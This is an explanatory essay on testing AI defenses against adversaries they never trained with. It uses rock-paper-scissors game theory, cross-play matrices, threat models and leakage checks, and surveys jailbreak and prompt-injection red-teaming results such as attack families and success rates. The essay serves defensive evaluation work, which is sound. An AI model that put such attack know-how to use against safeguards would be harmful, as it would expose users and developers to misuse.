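# Evaluating Defenses Against Adversaries the Defender Never Trained With

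## What a co-trained adversary is and why a defender can overfit to it

In adversarial co-training, two machine learning systems learn by opposing each other. The defender is the system its developers intend to use, such as a poker program or a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The adversary tries to make the defender lose or misbehave. As each side improves, the other gets harder practice. Developers hope this makes the defender robust, meaning that it performs well against any opponent it meets later.

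The opponent a defender later faces is usually one it never trained with. A co-trained adversary is one that the defender met during training, while a held-out adversary had no part in that training. A defender overfits to its co-trained adversary when it does well against that adversary and much worse against held-out ones. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) described this failure in agents that learn together by reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by rewards) and proposed a measure of it, joint-policy correlation. Game theory has terms for explaining why this overfitting happens, and a children's game can illustrate most of the explanation.

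### Rock-paper-scissors

Two players throw Rock, Paper or Scissors at the same moment. Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper, Rock beats Scissors. If a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the defender's payoffs are these:

| Defender throws | Adversary throws Rock | Adversary throws Paper | Adversary throws Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

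The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A player who always makes the same throw is using a pure strategy, and one who picks throws at random with fixed probabilities is using a mixed strategy.

Suppose the adversary in training always throws Rock. The defender tries its three options, finds that only Paper wins, and settles on Paper. It now wins every game, and more training cannot improve it, because Paper is the best response to Rock, meaning the strategy that does best against that fixed opponent. But when the defender meets a new opponent who always throws Scissors, it loses every game. Training solved the problem the developers posed, but that problem included only one opponent.

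A defender that does not know which adversary it will face should throw Rock, Paper and Scissors with equal probability, because every adversary then breaks even on average. To see why no other mix does this, suppose the defender throws them with probabilities r, p and s. An adversary who knows these probabilities expects to earn s − p by throwing Rock, r − s by throwing Paper and p − r by throwing Scissors. The three amounts add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the adversary has a winning reply. All of them are zero only when r = p = s = 1/3.

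If both players in rock-paper-scissors play uniformly at random, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined an equilibrium as a combination of strategies that "counters" itself, meaning that each player's strategy already earns the most it can against the others. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also earns at least a fixed amount against any opponent. This amount is called the value of the game, and it is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

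Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against a best response to it. For a pair of strategies, the paper averages the two players' shortfalls. Always-Paper earns −1 against Scissors, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible in this game. Uniform play has exploitability 0. A defender that throws Paper half the time and the other two a quarter each has exploitability 0.25, since Scissors earns 0.5 − 0.25 against it.

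Against the Rock-throwing adversary from training, Always-Paper earns 1 point per game, the half-Paper mixture earns 0.25 and uniform play earns 0. A developer who looked only at the training games would therefore rank the three defenders in the reverse of their worst-case order. Uniform play is unexploitable, but it gives up every point it could have taken from a predictable opponent.

### Training the two sides together

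In practice, the adversary usually learns too. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Adversarial training means training a defender on attacks so that it learns to resist them, whether the attacks come from a fixed collection or from an adversary that is still learning. The two overlap because, in a zero-sum game, each copy is rewarded when the other fails. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) therefore calls self-play "akin to adversarial training" and notes that one might expect it to produce robust players.

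Language models, the systems behind chatbots, face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user seeks output that the model's developers have forbidden, such as help with a cyberattack, and disguises the request, for instance by rewording it or presenting it as fiction. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or an email that the model reads while working, and the model follows them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this form indirect, and also counts a direct form, in which a user's own message overrides the developer's instructions.

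Jailbreaking can be modeled fairly well as a zero-sum game. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the adversary writes a prompt, the defender answers, and a scoring model rates the exchange between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the rating and the adversary tries to lower it. The game must include harmless requests, or the defender could win by refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues train both sides at once because they worry that when developers improve attacks against a fixed model and then patch the model against fixed attacks, each side overfits to the other's current flaws.

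Developers can time the updates in two ways. In alternating co-training, one side stays fixed while the other learns, and then they swap. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) swaps them after a set number of training steps. In simultaneous co-training, both sides update at once, each responding to what the other did before the update.

Whether the players update simultaneously or in turn changes where they end up. Suppose one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the second pays the first x times y. The equilibrium of this zero-sum game is x = y = 0. Each player adjusts its number by small steps of size η in whichever direction raises its own payoff (gradient descent, the standard training method in machine learning). With simultaneous updates, the new x is x + ηy and the new y is y − ηx, so x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² each round and the players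 spiral away from equilibrium. With alternating updates, the second player responds to the new x, and x² + y² + ηxy never changes. If η is less than 2, the players circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the general version of this for zero-sum games with unrestricted strategies.

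*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) covers games whose equilibrium gives every option some probability, such as rock-paper-scissors. It proves that the average of all the strategies played under alternating updates approaches equilibrium if the steps are small enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates. This helps a developer who can deploy the average, but one who deploys only the latest version gets a strategy that is still circling the equilibrium.

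### Three causes of overfitting

The Paper-playing defender failed because its adversary only ever threw Rock. An adversary can narrow like this even when it is free to try anything, because the usual reward gives no credit for variety. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, works through the arithmetic of a common training method. The adversary writes 16 attacks aimed at one forbidden behaviour, and each scores 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. Training then makes each attack more or less likely according to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen work, this value is about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure, whether the four successes are separate ideas or one idea in four wordings. Attacks that happen to work early therefore become more common, supply more of the next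 round's successes, and become more common again. Tava tentatively identifies this reward as the likely origin of the narrowing, since the evidence comes from a single random seed per condition.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the result attack strategy collapse. It sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm by 10 styles of attack, 120 cells in all, and computes how evenly the adversary's attacks are spread over the cells (the entropy of the distribution, divided by its maximum). Collapse means that this number has dropped below a chosen threshold while a few cells dominate. The measure depends on the grid, so an adversary could cover all 120 cells and still miss a style of attack that the grid leaves out.

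Czempin and Gleave also suggest that adversarial training may just move the defender to a new *local* equilibrium, where small changes by the known adversary can't beat it but an unseen adversary can. They suspect the cause is too little diversity among the training opponents, so the obvious remedy is to train against more varied ones.

Facing varied adversaries over time is not enough to make a defender robust when strategies beat each other in cycles. Suppose a defender and an adversary learn rock-paper-scissors by taking turns switching to the best response to the other's current throw. The defender starts on Paper, so the adversary switches to Scissors. The defender then switches to Rock, the adversary to Paper, the defender to Scissors, the adversary to Rock, and the defender back to Paper. Each of these six updates turned a loss into a win for the player who made it, but the defender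 ended where it started. It faced all three throws, and its exploitability was 1 throughout.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to an assumption built into self-play, that a player who beats the current opponent also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where each player has a single rating and the higher rating wins. The choice of training opponent then doesn't affect the final answer, because the best player is the best against everyone. Most real games mix a transitive part with a cyclic part, and a tester can miss the cycle. Someone who has seen only Rock and Paper would conclude that Paper is the stronger player, because those games contain no evidence of Scissors.

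The usual remedy for cycles is to train against a mixture of past opponents instead of just the latest one. In fictitious play, an old method of this type, each new strategy is a best response to an even mixture of all earlier ones.

Language models show behavior that looks like a cycle but may not be one. Yu and colleagues define adversarial forgetting by replaying attacks that beat an earlier version of the defender. The defender has forgotten if the attacks' average success rate has risen since then by more than a set tolerance. In rock-paper-scissors, a defender that plays Paper more must play something else less, but a model can learn to refuse one jailbreak without becoming vulnerable to another. When an old attack works again, the cause may therefore be forgetting during training rather than a cycle in the game. Replaying old attacks during training should help in either case.

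The remaining cause of overfitting is that the defender learns surface features of the attacks it sees. This can happen even when the adversary explores widely and no strategies cycle. In another version of the example, the adversary throws all three options equally often, but its thumb twitches before every Rock, and it has different tells before Paper and Scissors. The defender learns to read these tells and wins every game, but this skill doesn't help against a new opponent with different habits or none. More games against the same adversary would only confirm that reading the tells works.

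*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training rewards this in defenses against prompt injection. Developers train the model on prompts labelled "benign" or "attack". If the attacks nearly always come late in the prompt, contain certain words, or concern a few topics, then that feature may predict the label better than whatever the model can detect of the writer's intent. A rule that rejects every prompt with the feature then achieves a low training error without identifying what makes a prompt an attack. Li and colleagues concentrate on the harmless prompts that such a rule rejects, but the rule would also miss attacks that lack the feature. The remedy is to break the correlation in the training data, for example by adding harmless prompts that contain the words common in attacks, and attacks that don't contain them.

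These causes can reinforce one another. Yu and colleagues argue that a collapsed adversary trains a narrow defender, which pushes the adversary back into the same few regions, until training reaches a shallow equilibrium in which the defender looks safer than it is.

### What a falling attack success rate can mean

During co-training, developers watch the attack success rate, here the share of the adversary's attempts that succeed. Because both sides are changing, this rate can fall either because the defender has become more robust or because the adversary has got worse. Simione and Nolfi (2019) make the same point about the scores of robots that evolve as predators and prey in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. A flat curve is also ambiguous, since both sides may have stalled or both may be improving at the same pace.

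An adversary can also stop learning. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), a paper on evolutionary algorithms, describes the extreme case, disengagement, in which one side wins every contest. Every loser then has the same score, so selection cannot favour near misses over hopeless attempts, and the losing side drifts. The training method that Tava describes has the same problem. If all 16 attacks on a behaviour fail, each score equals the group's average, so every update is zero and the adversary learns nothing from them. A chart of attack success would stay flat near zero whether the adversary had stopped learning or the defender had become impregnable.

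One check is to play versions from different points in training against each other. Wallace and colleagues run each saved version of their adversary against earlier and later versions of the defender. If late adversaries beat early defenders more often than early adversaries did, the adversary has kept improving, and a falling success rate against the current defender is more likely to mean that the defender has improved too. Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress: local, against current opponents; historical, against past ones; and global, against all possible opponents, including new ones. Matches between saved versions measure historical progress well, but they measure global progress only to the extent that the training run produced varied opponents. For example, if no saved version of the adversary ever threw Scissors, Paper would be unbeaten against all of them.

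## Stating the claim and choosing which adversaries to hold out

In Rock Paper Scissors, the claim "Paper is a robust strategy" is true if the adversary always throws Rock and false if it may throw Scissors. Claims about larger systems must also specify the adversary before anyone can test them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the security term "threat model" for a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an adversary with no limits could alter the defender's weights (the numbers that training sets).

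### Five parts of a testable claim

Suppose a company has built an assistant that reads its users' email. The claim "The assistant is robust to prompt injection" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that an outsider will get the assistant to forward private data in fewer than 1% of tasks, even with a type of attack that the assistant never encountered in training. The claim assumes that the outsider writes the text of one incoming email per attempt, knows how the defense works but sees only the assistant's replies, and has 100 attempts per task and a day on one graphics processor. This version specifies what the adversary controls and can see, its compute and number of attempts, what counts as failure, and which adversaries the claim covers.

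The rules of a board game determine what the adversary controls, but for language models someone has to decide. Wallace and colleagues did this for each of their training environments, where the adversary could write part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. A fair test stays within the chosen limits. If the outsider in the example succeeds by sending two emails at once, the company has learned something useful, but its claim still stands because the attack was outside those limits.

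A claim should list what the adversary can access, because the same label can cover different kinds of access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full access to a model's internals, access to its outputs with their probabilities, and access to the final output alone. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the adversary can run the defender's network on any position but can't read its weights, which the paper calls gray-box access. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same term for an adversary that knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights. The defender should also assume that the adversary knows how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system,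 as with a cryptographic key.

Attempts and compute need separate limits, because one attempt can use far more compute than another. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compare two automated attacks on language models. GCG, which edits a prompt piece by piece using the model's gradients, needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) per prompt at its default settings. PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting the prompt for another, needs about 60,000.

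Researchers disagree about whether to limit compute at all. Nasr and colleagues give their adversaries a large compute budget because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much compute it takes to break. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly argues that a defender is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. By contrast, Czempin and Gleave score a defender by how many training steps an adversary needs to beat it, and one of Tseng and colleagues' definitions of robustness also depends on compute. Each position is reasonable for some claims. A tenfold increase in compute matters if it puts the attack beyond the people likely to attempt it, but anyone can run an attack for ten seconds. The claim should therefore include a compute budget and a reason why a real adversary would not exceed it.

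Failure also needs a definition, because changing it can change the result completely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and similar machines, warns against comparing success rates across attacks with different goals, because making a robot fail at its task is a different risk from steering it to a place the attacker chose. The defender needs an equally careful definition. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting on safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model, since a model's safeguards may differ between platforms.

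### How unfamiliar the adversary is

The adversaries a claim covers determine which ones the tester must hold out. An adversary can be unfamiliar to a defender in several ways, ranging roughly from a small difference from the training adversaries to a large one.

The held-out adversary closest to those used in training comes from the same method with a different random seed. This test is easy to run, and defenders still fail it. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move while an adversary added its own actions to theirs. Robots trained with a single adversary were highly exploitable by others of the same type, while robots trained with a population of adversaries remained robust. Passing this test shows that the defender did not just learn one opponent's quirks, but it gives little evidence about weaknesses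 that the method tends to miss on every seed.

Changing the adversary's training method addresses part of that problem. A tester might replace an adversary trained by reinforcement learning with one that searches by mutating and selecting prompts. If the defender also resists the new adversary, its robustness probably does not depend on the kinds of attack one algorithm tends to find. But two algorithms can find the same easy attack, so the tester should check that their attacks differ.

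When a tester holds out an attack family, a group of attacks that work in a similar way, the result depends heavily on where the tester draws the family's boundary. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned on four attack families. Success rates fell from 33.4% to 3.4% for held-out families that inject sentences, much as two of the training families inject text, but only from 25.4% to 20.2% for held-out families that use unusual Unicode characters or flood the input. Training on one family alone raised the success rate of the held-out flooding attacks by 6.2 percentage points. A single average over all the held-out families would hide these differences.

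*CHASE* (2026) shows that the choice of training attacks matters too. It ran the same defense training twice, once with attacks from an adversary trained by reinforcement learning and once with attacks from PAIR. The PAIR-trained defender improved sharply against PAIR, but its mean reduction in attack success was 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the other defender. The gap was widest on the attack families least like PAIR. Passing a test on one family supports a claim about that family and its close relatives.

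Developers can't have prepared, even by accident, for attacks invented after their defense was complete, which gives these attacks an advantage over any family that the tester sets aside. A tester can collect them by splitting attacks at a cutoff date. Passing this test suggests that the defense doesn't rely on its developers' knowledge of past attacks. However, most later attacks targeted other systems, so they may miss a weakness specific to this one.

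New goals and environments change the situation but may leave the adversary the same. Passing a test with them supports the claim that the defense carries over to new tasks. That evidence is valuable, but it is different in kind from what the rest of the scale provides.

A new adversary trained against the finished defender targets that defender's own weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues' Go programs beat the adversaries they had trained against, then lost to new ones. Surviving a new adversary is much stronger evidence than surviving a fixed collection of attacks, but the evidence only covers the budget and search method the tester used. Nasr and colleagues point out that such a test can show that a defense is broken but can never prove it robust.

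Human experts are at the far end of the range because they can change their whole approach when one idea fails. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, people collectively broke every defense, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Humans may not stay ahead, since Wallace and colleagues' adversary later found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios in another test, against 13% for human testers. Withstanding human experts supports a claim about people with similar skill, time and information, so a report needs to state all three.

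### A new environment is not a new adversary

An environment is the setting of the contest, such as a map, a robot's physics or the documents and tools that an assistant works with. Researchers often call a test "held-out" without saying whether the environment or the adversary was unfamiliar. For instance, Wallace and colleagues report that 0.05% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in held-out environments, but the attacks came from the same adversary used to train the model.

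A cooperation experiment shows that an agent can handle new environments well and still do worse with new partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, built a small grid world in which two agents earn a reward by meeting at one of two goals. They tested each agent with familiar and unfamiliar goal locations and partners, in all four combinations. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts coped well with new goal locations, so a test that changed only the locations would have shown almost no problem. These agents did worse with a new partner, and when both the partner and the locations were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners as well as varied layouts.

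These are partners, not adversaries, so the size of the drop may not carry over to zero-sum games, but the design does. There is also evidence that the two kinds of variety are related. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that training in varied environments improved coordination with new partners. Varied environments are therefore useful for training, but a tester can't infer one result from the other. *MAESTRO* (2023), which generates training opponents and environments together for two-player zero-sum games, rests on the idea that the two interact. An opponent may be harmless on an open map and dangerous in a maze. A defender could therefore pass against a new opponent and on a new map separately, yet fail when it faces both together.

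In *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), developers may train in the test's physical environment as much as they like but never see the other players who will appear there, so the test isolates generalization to unfamiliar players. The label "out-of-distribution" does not specify whether the players or the physical environment are unfamiliar. Vinitsky and colleagues use it for robots with changed mass or friction, and count unfamiliar adversaries as in-distribution because they act on the robot in the same way as the training adversaries.

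### How held-out adversaries leak into training

Leakage happens when information about the test attacks reaches the defender, or the people tuning it, before the test, which means the adversary was not really held out.

One way training and test attacks can overlap is by sharing seed prompts, the forbidden requests that an adversary starts from and then disguises. The defender can then pass the test by recognizing the requests. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixed, disjoint sets of seeds for training and testing. The evaluator should split the seeds before any adversary uses them, then search for exact and near duplicates. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) removed duplicates both within and across its datasets.

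Removing duplicates is not enough if the training and test sets still share a source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 18 public datasets. No attack appeared in more than one dataset. For one model, the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, so the chance of a wrong ranking rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

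A likely reason is that 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the source. Another classifier, using the same internal activity, identified the source correctly 89% of the time. Fomin does not attribute the gap to particular shortcuts, because removing the ones he had identified barely changed the score. Still, training a classifier to predict each prompt's source is a quick check. If the classifier succeeds easily, the tester should hold out whole sources.

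Holding out a whole source can still be too weak a test if a similar source remains in training. Fomin's detector recognized 71% of the prompts in two sets of plainly harmful requests when one dataset was held out at a time, but 45% when both sets were held out together.

A less obvious problem is that two adversaries built from the same base model may write similar attacks even if their training differed. A base model is the general-purpose model that developers adapt for a particular job. Evaluators can check for this problem by recording the origin of the defender, both adversaries and any model that judges the results, then repeating the test with an adversary from an unrelated base. A jump in attack success would suggest that the original adversary was too familiar to the defender. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports an attacker from the Gemma 4 family with 31 billion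 parameters, a different target with 26 billion, and a separate judge. Different sizes alone would not rule out a common origin, since developers often release one family in several sizes. In game-playing research, the equivalent concern is the version from which an adversary starts training. Tseng and colleagues started some of their new adversaries from an early version that did not yet use the known attack, to encourage different attacks.

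Public attack sets can also enter a model's training data. Beyer and colleagues found indirect evidence of this. Many safety-trained models assigned an extremely low probability to a stock opening phrase, even in reply to a harmless request for a blog post, probably because similar phrases appeared in harmful replies in their training data. This shows that the models had learned a format common in public test sets, but not how much that improved their scores. Developers can search their training data for the test attacks. Outsiders usually can't, but they can write new attacks of the same type and compare success rates. If the new attacks succeed much more often, leakage is a likely explanation. Beyer and colleagues also propose that dataset creators release new test sets regularly, perhaps every quarter.

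The last way information about held-out attacks can leak into a defense is through developers, who may adjust it after seeing the test results. Each threshold or saved version they choose this way passes on a little information, even if no attack text enters the training data. Vinitsky and colleagues chose their training settings on one group of altered robots and reported results on another. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) likewise excludes each held-out family from both validation and training. Fomin's study has a small leak of this kind. For models other than the main one, he chose which layer to read by its score on the held-out datasets, which probably makes those scores slightly too high. On the main model, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on the layer and position. Developers can guard against such leaks by logging every run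 on the test set and keeping another set unopened until the defense is final.

### Matching the test to the claim

The table pairs each kind of claim with the least demanding test that checks for the failure the claim rules out. A broad claim can also fail an easier test, but passing only easier tests leaves it untested. Every test uses a frozen defender, one that has stopped learning, and stays within the limits stated in the claim.

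| Claim about the defender | Weakest test that could refute it |
|---|---|
| It resists the adversary it trained with | Fresh games or attacks from the final version of that adversary |
| Its robustness does not depend on one training run | Adversaries from the same method with other random seeds |
| Its robustness does not depend on one training method | An adversary from another method, with the same access and budget |
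| It resists types of attack it has not seen | A distant attack family, absent from both training and tuning |
| It resists attacks that nobody had invented when it was built | Attacks that first appeared after the developers fixed the defense |
| Its robustness carries over to new tasks | The co-trained adversary with new goals or in new environments |
| It resists unfamiliar adversaries in unfamiliar environments | A held-out adversary in a held-out environment |
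| No adversary within a stated budget can reliably beat it | A new adversary trained against it with that budget |
| It resists skilled people | Human experts who know the defense and have the stated time and access |

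## Cross-play and fixed panels of opponents

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to measure how they perform against opponents they never trained with. For example, a developer can train a defender and its adversary a second time with a new random seed, then test the first defender against the second adversary. This tests whether the defender's robustness depends on a single training run, and nobody has to design a new attack. A panel is a fixed set of held-out adversaries. It takes more work to build, but it can include opponents that the developer's own training method would never produce.

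### Joint-policy correlation

In a cross-play test, the tester repeats the whole training several times, changing only the random seed, and then freezes every agent. The first player from each run plays the second player from every run, and the results form a square matrix. Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal, and pairs that didn't are in the other cells. Scores should be similar across the matrix if the agents learned to play the game in general, but worse outside the diagonal if they learned each other's habits.

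Lanctot and colleagues call this a joint-policy correlation matrix (a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions). Each cell holds the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 games. They measure overfitting by the proportional loss, (D − O)/D, where D is the average of the cells on the diagonal and O is the average of the cells off it.

The main test was laser tag on a grid, where each agent sees only the area around it, mostly in front. An agent that hits its opponent twice with a light beam scores a point and sends the opponent to a new starting place. On the easiest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44, while pairs that had not scored 20.03, or 34.2% lower. The table gives the results for all the games, first for agents that learned side by side and then for agents that trained against mixtures of policies.

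| Game (map) | Side by side: together | Strangers | Loss | Mixtures: together | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag (small2) | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag (small3) | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag (small4) | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
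| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

The published losses for small3 don't match the losses (60.7% and 13.1%) calculated from the averages beside them, but both sets of losses show the same pattern.

In gathering, the agents collect apples and can't tag each other. In pathfind, both agents earn a point once both reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues think agents that hadn't trained together did almost as well in these games as those that had because the players didn't need to coordinate. *PillagerBench* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents in the video game Minecraft, found a similar contrast after an agent practiced against a copy of itself. The agent's average margin against built-in opponents improved from −8 points to −1.8 where the opponent's strategy mattered little, but fell from +3 to −5.2 where it mattered a lot. A small cross-play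 gap is therefore informative only if the opponent's choices can affect the result.

The mixtures in the table come from a method with ten levels. Agents at level 0 act at random, and each higher level learns to respond to a mixture of policies from its own level and those below. The method cut the losses in laser tag by 28.7, 54.3 and 56.7 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On small4, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. These figures are for agents that also play a mixture of all their levels. Playing only the top level raised the loss to 14.7% on small2 and 27% on small3, but lowered it to 11.8% on small4.

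The proportional loss can shrink even when agents do worse with strangers. In pathfind, mixture training eliminated the loss, but strangers averaged 91.49 together instead of 106.32. The loss disappeared because the average for agents trained together fell to the same level. In laser tag, strangers' scores rose on all three maps, so the improvement there is real. A tester should always publish both averages along with the ratio.

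Adding the two players' rewards also hides which player did worse. In laser tag, a lower total means only that strangers made fewer tags between them. In a zero-sum game such as poker, which Lanctot and colleagues also studied, the total would be zero in every cell. For these games, their appendix gives each player a separate matrix and loss.

### A matrix for attack and defense

For language models, each cell of a cross-play table can record how often an adversary's attacks succeed against a chatbot. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot and its adversary together three times, freezes all six models, and has each adversary attack each chatbot.

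| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 4% | 22% | 31% |
| Defender 2 | 18% | 6% | 27% |
| Defender 3 | 25% | 27% | 5% |

The defenders' own adversaries succeed 5% of the time on average, and adversaries they never trained with succeed 25% of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points. A company that looked only at its training runs would have reported 5%. The gap in points is a better summary here than the proportional change, which depends on whether the tester counts blocked or successful attacks. The rate of blocked attacks falls by (95 − 75)/95, or 21%, while the rate of successful attacks grows fivefold.

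A gap can also appear because some adversaries are stronger than others. Suppose adversary 1 succeeds 10% of the time against any defender, and adversaries 2 and 3 succeed 30% of the time against any defender. Someone who tested only defender 1 would see a 10% success rate for its own adversary and 30% for the other two, and would wrongly conclude that it had overfit. The complete matrix avoids this mistake because each adversary appears once on the diagonal and twice off it, so the diagonal and off-diagonal averages are both 23.3%.

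Even a complete matrix can mislead if strong adversaries produce strong defenders. For example, one run might yield a weak adversary and, for lack of practice, a weak defender, while another yields a strong adversary and a strong defender. Suppose each adversary succeeds 30% of the time against its own defender. After a swap, the strong adversary beats the weak defender 90% of the time, and the weak adversary beats the strong defender 10% of the time. The swapped pairs average 50%, 20 points above the diagonal, although neither defender learned anything specific to its training partner.

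The company can rule out this explanation by comparing individual cells. Adversary 2 does better than adversary 1 against defender 1 (22% against 4%) but worse against defender 2 (6% against 18%). No ranking of the adversaries by strength fits both results, so the defenders must be better at resisting the particular adversaries they trained with. It would also help to run all three adversaries against the chatbot as it was before adversarial training. If they rarely succeed even then, they are too weak for a small gap in the matrix to mean much.

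The gap between strangers and co-trained adversaries also depends on which side trained last. Suppose a defender and an adversary learn rock-paper-scissors by taking turns switching to the best response to each other. The defender wins every game against this adversary if training stops just after the defender's turn, and loses every game if it stops one update later. Strangers whose runs stopped at unrelated points in the cycle beat the defender in about a third of games either way. Their win rate minus the co-trained adversary's is therefore +33 points in the first case and −67 points in the second. A tester should report the order of the final updates and, where possible, average over several saved versions from late in training, including some from just after each side's turn.

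Finally, the cells are not independent. Eight runs give 56 pairings of strangers, but one bad run affects 14 of them, so a margin of error calculated from 56 supposedly independent results would be much too narrow. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) avoid this by estimating the error from pairings of strangers in which each run appears only once. They also found that cross-play scores tend to fall into several clusters, which a handful of seeds could miss.

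Their paper belongs to research on cooperative games, where the current use of the word "cross-play" comes from. The best-known of these games is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on each other's hints. Agents that train together can invent private conventions, for example that a hint about color means "play your newest card". A new partner that takes the hint literally will play badly, even if both agents are highly skilled.

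### Training against a population of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues use an analogy to explain why their robots overfit to a single adversary. They imagine a robot learning to walk east in a side wind, which represents the adversary. If the wind at each spot always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there, and it may fall over when the wind drops or comes from the south. With several adversaries, some can push from the north and others from the south, so the robot has to learn a more careful walk.

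Their method draws one adversary at random from a population of three or five at the start of each training episode. The adversaries get no reward for being different, so they differ only through their random starting weights and the randomness of training. The evidence that this made the robots more robust comes from swapping adversaries between seeds, as in a cross-play matrix. With three adversaries, the robots scored about as well against adversaries from other seeds as against the ones they trained with.

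Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries in the population may simply have been weaker, which is plausible because each one trains on only a share of the episodes. Each cell of the matrix for three adversaries also averages over all three, which could hide a dangerous one. Attacking the population-trained robots with the adversaries from the single-adversary runs would be a more direct check, but the paper instead relies on tests in altered physics. The researchers chose training settings using a validation set that varied the robot's mass and friction over a grid. The holdout set had eight new combinations of high and low friction on different surfaces and parts of the body. The table gives the average reward over ten seeds.

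| Robot | Test set | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 |
| Hopper | Holdout | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| Half-Cheetah | Validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 |
| Half-Cheetah | Holdout | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant | Validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 |
| Ant | Holdout | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

Training with a single adversary lowered validation scores by 7.4% on Hopper and 1.2% on Half-Cheetah, and barely changed Ant's. But it nearly doubled Hopper's holdout score, so a single adversary can sometimes help. Populations of adversaries did better than a single one in most cases, though on Ant's holdout set five were no better than one. Hopper's holdout score rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then generally declined, perhaps because a fixed amount of training was split among more adversaries.

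Neither test set contains an adversary, so only the swaps between seeds test the robots against unfamiliar ones.

### Fixed panels

A fixed panel has an advantage over co-trained adversaries because its members don't change. If a defender starts winning more often against the panel, the reason can't be that the opponents became worse.

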